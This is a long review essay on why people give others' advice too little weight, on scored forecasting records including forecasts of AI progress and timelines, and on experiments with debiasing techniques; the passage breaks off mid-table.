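Besides giving advice too little weight on average, people adjust that weight too little for the quality of the advice. *Context of advice*, a review chapter in Jaquiery's Oxford doctoral thesis (2021), describes an experiment in which Schultze and others told participants that the advice came from a random number generator. Participants gave it roughly as much weight as advice from people without any stated expertise, though the right weight was zero. In other experiments, people gave the advice of two, four or eight advisers about the same weight as that of one. If eight advisers are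 independent and each is as good as the judge, the judge should move eight-ninths of the way to their average. Someone who moves 0.36 of the way will have a typical error almost twice as large as necessary.

People seem to give too little weight specifically to information from others. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies that clearly showed this bias, and only a handful that showed the opposite bias or none. In some of these studies, participants had to learn which of two options paid better. They learned well from their own results but made poor use of other people's choices, so a general reluctance to change one's mind doesn't explain the pattern.

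### Ignoring, adopting and averaging

An average weight of 39% on advice could mean that everyone moves 39% of the way, or that some people move halfway and others don't move at all. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 revised estimates from 49 studies, separates these possibilities by treating each estimate as the result of two steps. The judge first decides whether to ignore the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then, if compromising, how far to move. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed data from three studies and found that the weights clustered in three groups.

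Helmer and colleagues found that compromise was the most common response overall and that people seldom adopted advice completely. But responses varied a great deal across studies and participants, and in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

Ignoring advice some of the time reduces accuracy more than the average weight suggests. Suppose a judge with an equally good adviser ignores the advice on 28% of questions and splits the difference on the rest. The average weight is 0.36, as in the first case above, but the average squared error is 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64, which makes the typical error 13% larger than necessary instead of 4%. The loss would be smaller if judges ignored advice mainly on the questions where they had good reason to trust themselves.

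### Believing oneself the better judge

The simplest explanation for discounting is that people think they are more accurate than the adviser. Wang and Du (2018) tested this in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* by asking students in China to estimate the number of coins in photographs. In the first study, 50 students gave a weight of 0.24 to an adviser they were told nothing about. In the third, 104 students gave a weight of 0.51 to an adviser described as trained and capable, and 0.20 to one described as untrained. Blurring the photographs made students less confident and raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45.

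In the first study, students' confidence in their own estimates and their trust in the advice together accounted for about half of the variation in how much weight they gave it. But they rated their trust after revising their estimates, so some may have ignored the advice for another reason and then reported not trusting it. A better test would measure how accurate people think they and their adviser are, and check whether they still discount the advice when they think the two are equally accurate.

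### Seven artificial advisers

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants at a university in Milan watched a cloud of dots for half a second. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest moved randomly. They marked the direction they thought they had seen and gave the probability that their answer was close enough to the true direction to count as accurate. They then saw an adviser's answer and confidence beside their own, made a final decision, and learned the true direction. Better first and final answers earned them more money.

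Each participant worked with seven advisers, 54 rounds with each, and knew they were artificial. The researchers built the advisers from that person's earlier results. Six differed from the participant in one respect, and the seventh, "Alter Ego", matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and the link between the two. The researchers also built a Bayesian model that made the best use of everything the participant could know at each point. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more accurate the model's final answers were in the first experiment (46 participants).

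| Adviser, compared with the participant | Accuracy lost by the participant |
|---|---|
| Accurate 20 points more often | 12 |
| Accurate 20 points less often | 1 |
| 20 points more confident, equally accurate | 3 |
| 20 points less confident, equally accurate | 4 |
| Confidence a good guide to its accuracy | 8 |
| Confidence no guide to its accuracy | 0 |
| Alter Ego: the same in all three respects | 4 |

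Chance could explain the losses of three points or less.

Advice raised the share of accurate answers from 42% to 51%. When participants' first answers and the adviser's were about equally good, participants' final answers were more accurate than either. But participants moved only 0.36 of the way toward the adviser's answer on average. The right figure was about 0.5, because the advisers were, on average, as accurate as the participants. Even with the most accurate adviser, the average weight on advice stayed below 0.5, and participants' final answers were accurate 6 percentage points less often than the adviser's, so they would have done better to copy the adviser every time.

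Averaging isn't always best in this task, because someone who misses the motion may guess a direction that is far off, and the midpoint between that guess and a good one is also wrong. In that case it is better to pick one of the two answers. But an equally good adviser's answer will be the better one about half the time, so the average weight should still be close to 0.5.

Participants' answers to questions after each set of rounds bear most directly on sceptical asymmetry. They thought 55% of their own first answers had been accurate, and 56% of the adviser's. Both figures were about ten points too high. They also recognized that the more accurate adviser was better than they were and that the less accurate one was worse. So although they judged the advisers fairly, they gave them too little weight.

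Participants might have been unsure of these judgments, so Zonca and colleagues ran a second experiment with 43 new people. Before each set of rounds, participants saw a screen listing their own and the adviser's accuracy and average confidence, with a graph of how well each one's confidence predicted accuracy. The average weight was 0.35. The information did not bring people significantly closer to the best use of advice overall, although they responded somewhat better when the adviser was more confident than they were. It reduced their overconfidence but did not remove it. On average they gave their first answers a 63% chance of being accurate, but 47% were.

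Zonca and colleagues identify two separate errors. The first is a general preference for one's own answer. Participants also departed about seven times as far from the best use of the adviser's confidence as from the best use of their own. The second is that people don't act fully on what they know. Participants gave more weight to better advisers, but the difference in weight was much smaller than it should have been. They also followed advisers who were more confident but no more accurate.

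Participants varied widely around these averages. The third who used advice best improved by 13 points on average, while the worst third gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers. People who were less accurate to begin with also tended to be more overconfident, and overconfident people made worse use of advice, so those who most needed help tended to benefit less from it.

The study had only 89 participants and one visual task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings. Human advisers have motives and reputations, and most real decisions don't come with immediate feedback. But participants still discounted advice when several of the usual reasons for doing so were removed. Feedback should have made it easier to learn how much weight each adviser deserved, and a dot-watching program has no motive to deceive.

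### Access to one's own reasons

People know the reasons for their own estimates but usually can't see the adviser's, and defenders of discounting argue that this justifies trusting one's own estimate more. Someone who estimated the coins in a jar by counting one layer and multiplying knows how they reached their answer, but for all they know, the adviser only glanced at the jar.

But an adviser isn't less accurate just because the judge can't see their reasons, and the judge's own reasons are already reflected in the first estimate. Knowing those reasons only helps the judge tell which of their own estimates are good. Suppose a judge's typical error is twice as large on half of the questions as on the other half, and the judge knows which half is which. The adviser's accuracy varies just as much, but the judge can't tell when. The best weight to give the advice is then about 0.29 on the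 judge's good questions and 0.62 on the bad ones, an average of 0.45. The defence therefore justifies some discounting, but the judge's errors would have to be more than five times as large on the bad questions to justify an average weight of 0.36. Zonca's participants could also see how confident the adviser was each time, which weakens the defence further.

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the defence that people favour their own estimates because they remember the reasons for them. They used the same trick as in their experiments on logic problems. In an online study, Americans estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw another person's estimate for each and could revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers showed participants a false answer as their own and presented their real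 answer as the other person's. If the defence is right, participants should have favoured the "advice" on those questions, giving it a weight above 0.5.

| Experiment | Weight of ordinary advice | Weight of one's own answer presented as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: arbitrary answer credited to the participant | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2: answer for another country credited to the participant | 0.20 | 0.26 |
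| 3: as in 2, with one year taken off both numbers | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4: as in 3, answering as fast as possible | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In all four experiments, participants stayed closer to the estimate they believed was their own, even when they had actually given it for a different country. Time pressure didn't reduce this discounting of the other person's estimate, so the effect probably doesn't depend on people thinking up new reasons for the answer on the screen.

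Participants did give their disguised answers more weight than ordinary advice, and the difference was statistically significant in every experiment except the fourth. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people find a number more credible when they have seen it before. Participants may also have partly remembered why they chose it. The experiments excluded the 16–32% of participants who said they had noticed the trick, and few people have detailed reasons for guesses about topics such as life expectancy in Brazil. The results are therefore good evidence that people discount advice even when they have no better access to their own reasons than to the adviser's, but weaker evidence about judgments they have spent a week on.

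Jaquiery and Trouche et al. both describe similar evidence from Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel, who found that people use advisers' estimates with little bias if they haven't yet formed an opinion. So people can combine estimates well enough, but they have trouble when one of the estimates is their own.

### Keeping independent information in the group

Discounting may also help other people. If everybody copies everybody else, a group repeats one person's estimate and loses the benefit of independent ones. Morin and colleagues consider whether people rely on their own information partly to avoid this, even if it makes their own estimates somewhat less accurate. They found only two studies of whether generous motives play a part. In one, more altruistic people were more likely to gather information for themselves. The other found no such link.

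This is a good reason to form an estimate before hearing anyone else's and to tell the group what it was, but it doesn't justify a poor final estimate. In the judge-adviser experiment, the judge records an independent answer before the advice arrives, so the group would lose nothing if the judge then moved halfway toward the advice.

### Caution against deception

Mercier and Sperber's idea that listeners guard against misleading speakers could also explain why people discount advice, since an adviser may be lying or have something to gain. Trouche and colleagues propose an evolved habit of this kind, "vigilant conservatism", which makes people favour what they already believe until they trust the speaker or hear a good argument.

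Jaquiery used computer simulations, described in the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, to test whether such a habit could evolve. In each generation, 1,000 simulated agents made 60 estimates with advice from one another. More accurate agents were more likely to have offspring, which inherited the weight their parent gave to its own estimates. Agents evolved to discount advice when advisers sometimes gave extreme answers in the wrong direction, when advice was less accurate than the agents' own estimates, or when honest agents expressed their confidence on different scales.

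Jaquiery reports that misleading advice on only 0.6–0.9% of occasions raised agents' weight on their own estimates to 70–80%, the range that experiments usually find. That is hard to reconcile with the formula for the best weight on advice. Misleading answers had at most about 15 times the squared error of ordinary ones, so at this frequency they would raise the advisers' average squared error by about a tenth and lower the best weight on advice from 50% to about 48%. To justify a weight of 25%, advisers would have to mislead about one time in seven. Deceit can make discounting advice sensible, but it has to be fairly common or very damaging to explain how much people discount.

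Morin and colleagues raise a different objection, that in most of these experiments the "adviser" is a participant who may not know that anybody will see their answer, so there is no message to be suspicious of. When participants in another type of experiment knew that later players would see their choices, those players seemed to trust them more, not less. Morin and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, since no experiment had directly varied whether people meant to communicate. A habit that evolved to protect people from liars might also operate when nobody is lying, which would explain the discounting but wouldn't make it correct.

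People do become more cautious about advice when they have reason to. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a later chapter of the thesis, participants estimated dates on a timeline with help from two advisers that worked the same way. Jaquiery told them that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Even when participants had rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second. Only 15 people contributed to that comparison. The difference was smaller, 0.55 against 0.44, in a second experiment that used groups of advisers and kept data from 46 people.

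Suspicion explains only part of why participants gave advice too little weight in these experiments. They did so even when they had been assured that the adviser was doing their best to help. In the first experiment, participants' initial estimates were wrong by about 19 years on average and the honest adviser's by about 8, so the best weight for the adviser's estimate was roughly 0.85. In the second, with errors of about 15 and 9 years, it was roughly 0.73.

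## What forecasters' scored records show

People care about questions on elections, wars and new technology, and events later settle their forecasts. By contrast, people can usually dispute the quality of an argument, and few have strong feelings about the number of coins in a jar. When two rivals write down probabilities beforehand, the same formula scores both, whatever each thinks of the other's motives.

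### Tetlock's political experts

From the mid-1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he analysed about 82,000 of their probability estimates. A typical question asked whether a ruling party would lose seats, hold about the same number or gain some, so somebody who knew nothing could give each of the three answers a probability of one third.

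On average, the experts did no better than that. Things they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and things they called certain or nearly certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Specialists were barely more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than either group.

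Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended less on their politics or qualifications than on how they thought. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust each of them, and used a questionnaire to place experts on a scale between the two. Foxes were better calibrated, while hedgehogs did worst when making long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Tetlock thought hedgehogs' knowledge gave them more reasons to believe that their favourite idea would eventually prevail.

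### How experts excused their failed forecasts

When Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, many did not accept that they had been wrong. Some said they had only got the timing wrong, and others blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen. Some said the event had almost happened. For example, experts who in 1988 expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the attempted coup of August 1991. Those who expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

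Such excuses are sometimes correct, and the Quebec vote was close. They become a double standard when people accept them only for their own side. Tetlock tested this in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). Experts tended to accept that history had nearly gone another way when this excused one of their failed forecasts, but to reject the idea when it threatened a theory they held. An expert who trusts nuclear deterrence, for instance, may deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war, even though they would use "it almost happened" to excuse a failed forecast of their own.

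Nobody can score a near miss, so we can't tell from any single case whether an expert was being unfair. But Tetlock could measure how far some experts should have changed their minds, because before the event they had estimated how likely their own view of the situation was to be right, and how likely each outcome was if they were right and if their rivals were. Suppose an expert was 80% sure of their own view, and gave an outcome a 20% chance under that view and a 60% chance under the rival one. If that outcome happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the expert's odds of 4 to 1 by 0.2/0.6, giving 4 to 3, so the expert should now be about 57% sure.

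Experts whose forecasts had failed lowered their confidence by much less than they had said beforehand they should, and hedgehogs lowered theirs least. Experts whose forecasts had come true raised their confidence by closer to the amount they had said they should. This is better evidence of bias than uneven ratings of other people's studies, because the experts themselves set the standard before they knew the outcome.

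### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers, nearly all with university degrees, to forecast, for example, whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date.

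Volunteers could change their forecasts whenever they liked. For each day a question was open, the project calculated a Brier score from a person's latest forecast, then averaged these scores over the days. People chose which questions to answer, so for some analyses the researchers measured each score against the average for that question, to keep anyone from looking skilled just by picking easy ones.

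These forecasters were far better calibrated than Tetlock's experts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore et al., 2017) analysed three years of forecasts and found that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Most of the excess was in the most confident forecasts. As information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Among people who worked in teams and had received calibration training, the excess was 1 point.

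We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the scoring. The volunteers knew someone would check every forecast, and they got regular feedback. But Tetlock's experts also answered different questions, often about events years away, and many had public reputations to defend.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. The more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and actively open-minded thinking. They also spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied almost 500 questions over four years and found that the best forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. Less skilled forecasters tended to restate their first answer or make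 a few large changes.

Part of the link between revising forecasts and accuracy comes from the scoring method. Suppose two people give an event a 40% chance, and it doesn't happen. The first never returns to the question and scores 0.16 every day, where lower is better. The second lowers the forecast steadily to 0 by the closing date and averages about 0.05. The second person looks three times as accurate but may only have had more time to read the news. However, people who made smaller changes also made better first forecasts, and extra time to revise can't explain that.

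There is also a mathematical reason to be wary of large swings. Someone who uses evidence properly can't expect to revise their forecast in a particular direction, because they should already have moved it that way. It follows that the average squared revision equals the average fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the squared revisions should therefore add up to 0.25 on average, including the last step to 0 or 1. A hundred changes of 5 points reach that total, and three changes of 30 points exceed it. A forecaster whose squared revisions regularly add up to more than the expected total is overreacting to news.

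Each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into special teams and called them "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. Almost none would have kept it by luck alone, so most of their advantage was skill.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People with good forecasting records also disagree with experts, and one tournament was designed to see whether the two sides could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate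 forecasts and for reasons that improved other participants' forecasts.

According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and debate hardly brought the two groups closer. Meeting halfway would have put both at about 1.7%, or 1.1% if they had taken the geometric mean of their odds.

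The superforecasters had fair reason to trust their own judgement because they had proven records, and the experts because they knew more about their subjects. But the records covered questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody had shown that the experts' knowledge made them accurate about events decades away. If neither reason is strong over decades, both groups should have revised their forecasts substantially.

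The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. The institute had chosen participants for their disagreement, so their reluctance to change their minds may not be typical.

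### What the follow-up found

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain.

However, both groups expected much less progress in AI than there was, and superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

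| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended mostly on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single test, which would favour the experts' view of AI by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1.

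Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which helped them on climate technology but hurt them on AI. Their general forecasting skill doesn't seem to have helped them identify which field was about to change quickly.

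Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Tetlock's experts had also done worse than similar rules. The no-change rule had an advantage on some questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about 1 standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. Most people would therefore have gained more by averaging their forecasts with their opponents' than by working out which group was better.

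The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people's accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their views about long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. So neither side can cite its recent accuracy as a reason to dismiss the other's view of 2100.

### How AI forecasters explained their errors

Later scores also show forecasters underestimating AI progress, though not on every measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a forecasting survey with what happened. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

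In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded several groups' forecasts of AI progress, and his own, over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

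Todd gives specific reasons for his errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a score that rises from 2% to 4% will next rise to 8%, not 6%. Unlike "the timing was off", these explanations identify mistakes he could fix, and Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate once he fixed them.

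The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has publicly revised its dates several times. The group's *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered that the most likely year, but their median dates were later. The group had published its members' forecasts beforehand, so anyone could check that "we only meant the most likely year" was not an excuse made up afterward, as it often is.

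Over 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved their dates later. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original estimates, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could outperform the best engineers at AI companies slipped to 2029 and Lifland's to about 2032. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% when averaged over individual predictions. Forecasters therefore have to choose how to grade themselves even when they know the outcomes.

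During 2026, they moved their dates earlier again. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

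Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

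They admit that their model was wrong and state how large the surprise was, which most of Tetlock's experts avoided doing. To explain the error, they tried changing the model's settings and structure to see what would have predicted the speed-up, but they call this work "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions.

A surprise of this size does justify a large revision. Suppose the forecasters had been 90% sure that their model was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had an even chance if it wasn't. The model gave the speed-up a 4% chance, so after seeing it, their confidence in the model should fall to about 42%. That also limits how far they can rely on the model afterwards. One of their new estimates, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulations that matched the speed-up, and those may be wrong too if the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues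 also used simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

No outcome has yet shown that the new dates are better than the old ones. The forecasters revised the dates because of METR's estimate, and outsiders can check only part of that estimate. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR said the public version left out most of the evidence that would be most useful for judging its main conclusions. The public data support the finding that scores are rising faster, but offer much less support for the 80% figure.

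Other forecasters also moved their dates. Some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that many of the people making these revisions were correcting an earlier failure to update. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). If people could have predicted that the report would make them revise their dates, they should have revised them before it came out. But he also thinks some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

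Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly because METR's evidence covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that. Both criticisms can be right, since forecasters can be too slow to accept evidence about one question and too quick to apply it to another.

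### Volunteers, short questions and rare disasters

The people in these records are not typical. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters volunteered their spare time and knew they would be scored. Their good calibration shows what people can do under those conditions, but we shouldn't expect it in someone arguing over dinner or writing a newspaper column.

Tournaments also need questions that resolve clearly and fairly soon, and skill at those may not carry over to other questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them mostly by taking technical trends seriously. For example, most of the technical forecasts that Kokotajlo made years earlier in *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Someone with a good record on AI benchmarks therefore has reason to trust their next benchmark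 forecast, but little reason to trust their view of how governments will respond.

Scored records help least with the rarest and most serious events. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If it survives until 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03. More than a hundred independent risks with the same two estimates would have to pass without disaster before the evidence favoured the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

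The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

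## Trials of methods for doubting oneself more evenly

Most people judge arguments and estimates without the scoring and feedback that tournament forecasters get, so researchers have looked for simpler ways to make people check their own beliefs as carefully as they check other people's.

### Asking for fairness, and asking people to consider the opposite

Asking people to be fair did little in Taber and Lodge's experiments, and most of the students Pronin studied denied overrating themselves even after a warning.

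Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested two instructions for judging evidence, using the two invented death penalty studies from the 1979 experiment. The researchers told one group to weigh the evidence as impartially as a judge or juror. They told another to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. A third group got no special instruction. The group told to be impartial rated the studies about as unevenly as the group with no instruction, while asking about the opposite result removed most of the unevenness. In a second experiment, people chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a particular trait, such as extraversion. They tested the idea more evenly when the researchers drew their attention to the opposite possibility than when the researchers asked them to be unbiased.

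The "opposite" question also guards against using a prior belief twice. A supporter of the death penalty who imagines the same study with the opposite result rates the study on its methods alone, so their prior belief counts only once, when they combine it with the result.

Lord and colleagues' two experiments had only 150 participants, but similar instructions have worked on other tasks. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had car experts value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The price swayed them less if they first listed arguments against it. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people give better calibrated ranges when asked for each end separately, which makes them search their memory once for a low answer and again for a high one.

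These experiments measured the effect in the same session as the instruction. They show that people can judge more evenly when someone prompts them with the right question, but they don't show whether people keep asking it on their own.

### Averaging one's first estimate with a second

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, turned the same idea into a method for numerical estimates. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, then unexpectedly asked for a second date for each. About half the students simply guessed again. The others saw their first estimates and followed four steps:

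1. Assume that the first estimate is off the mark.
2. Think of a few reasons why, and which assumptions could have been wrong.
3. Decide whether these reasons make the first estimate too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two estimates. Averaging can help even if the second estimate is no better than the first. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, the average is closer to the truth whenever the second estimate is between 70 and 110.

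By the study's measure, averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 percentage points for students who followed the four steps and 0.3 points for those who just guessed again. Averaging a student's first estimate with a random other student's reduced it by 7.1 points. Nearly three quarters of the students who followed the steps became more accurate and about a quarter less accurate.

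White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage for the four steps. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement on each question and taken each student's median. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time. Each repeat counted as zero improvement, which helped make the median zero for 29 of these 51 students. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging the two answers. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to 126.

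In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accept that the advantage depends on the measure of accuracy. They argue that people's reluctance to change an answer is a real obstacle, and that a measure should count it as a benefit when an instruction overcomes this reluctance. This is a fair point about how the instruction works, but a person who wants smaller errors will care more that the typical error fell equally in both groups.

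The third step may even do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine preregistered studies with 8,465 participants, some of whom were asked to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. In one study, participants estimated figures such as the share of survey respondents who would prefer politics to sports. The average of the two guesses beat the first guess 55% of the time when people just guessed again, but 49% when they had to choose a direction first.

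Gaertig and Simmons attribute this to how people make second guesses. People who simply guess again tend to move toward the middle of the scale, which usually helps because about three quarters of first guesses were too extreme. People who are asked whether their first guess was too high or too low often don't know, and they moved further from the middle more often than people who simply guessed again (40% of the time against 29%). The question did help when the true answer was extreme, because first guesses were then too moderate. People therefore can't tell whether the question will help them unless they know whether the answer is extreme.

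A related method is to make the second estimate from someone else's point of view. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* suggests imagining how a friend one often disagrees with would answer. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* tests this method in five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults. A reanalysis that allowed for differences between questions found no benefit. Three more preregistered experiments with 2,884 people, reported in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, seem to explain the conflict. The method improved answers to hard questions and worsened answers to easier ones. This makes sense, because imagining a disagreeing view mostly adds error to an estimate that was already good. People therefore need to know which questions they find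 hard, and overconfident people are often wrong about that.

### Why another person's estimate helps more

Averaging one's own guesses improves accuracy even without special instructions, but the possible gain is limited. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed the number of objects in a giant plastic champagne glass for a share of €100,000, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Averaging two guesses made at the same moment reduced the squared error by 16–18%, and averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. Visitors chose when to guess, so something other than the delay may explain part of this difference. A preregistered replication of an earlier laboratory study found no benefit from waiting.

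Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the variation in people's guesses into random noise, which changes each time a person guesses, and a personal bias, which stays the same. They estimate that the variance of the personal biases is about twice that of the noise. Averaging one's own guesses only removes noise, while averaging with another person reduces both. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the personal bias a variance of 2, the average squared errors are as follows. (Any error that everyone shares adds the same amount to each row.)

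| What a person averages | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one guess) | 3 |
| Two of their own guesses | 2.5 |
| An unlimited number of their own guesses | 2 |
| One of their own guesses and one by someone else | 1.5 |

A person who moved only 0.36 of the way toward someone else's guess, as Zonca's participants did with their advisers, would have an average squared error of 1.6, which is lower than anyone could achieve by guessing again any number of times. People who want to correct for their own errors therefore gain more from another person's estimate, even if they give it too little weight, than from questioning themselves.

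### Training with a game or a video

Instructions work on one task at a time. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could have broader and longer-lasting effects. IARPA, which also sponsored the forecasting tournament, funded the research because these biases affect intelligence analysts.

In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports one's idea) and the fundamental attribution error, and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions designed to bring out the biases. After each level they rated their own bias, learned how biased they had actually been and did practice problems. Participants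 took a test of all three biases before the training, just after it and, if they returned, two months later. The table gives the reduction in each bias as an effect size (d).

| Bias | Game, just after | Game, two months later | Video, just after | Video, two months later |
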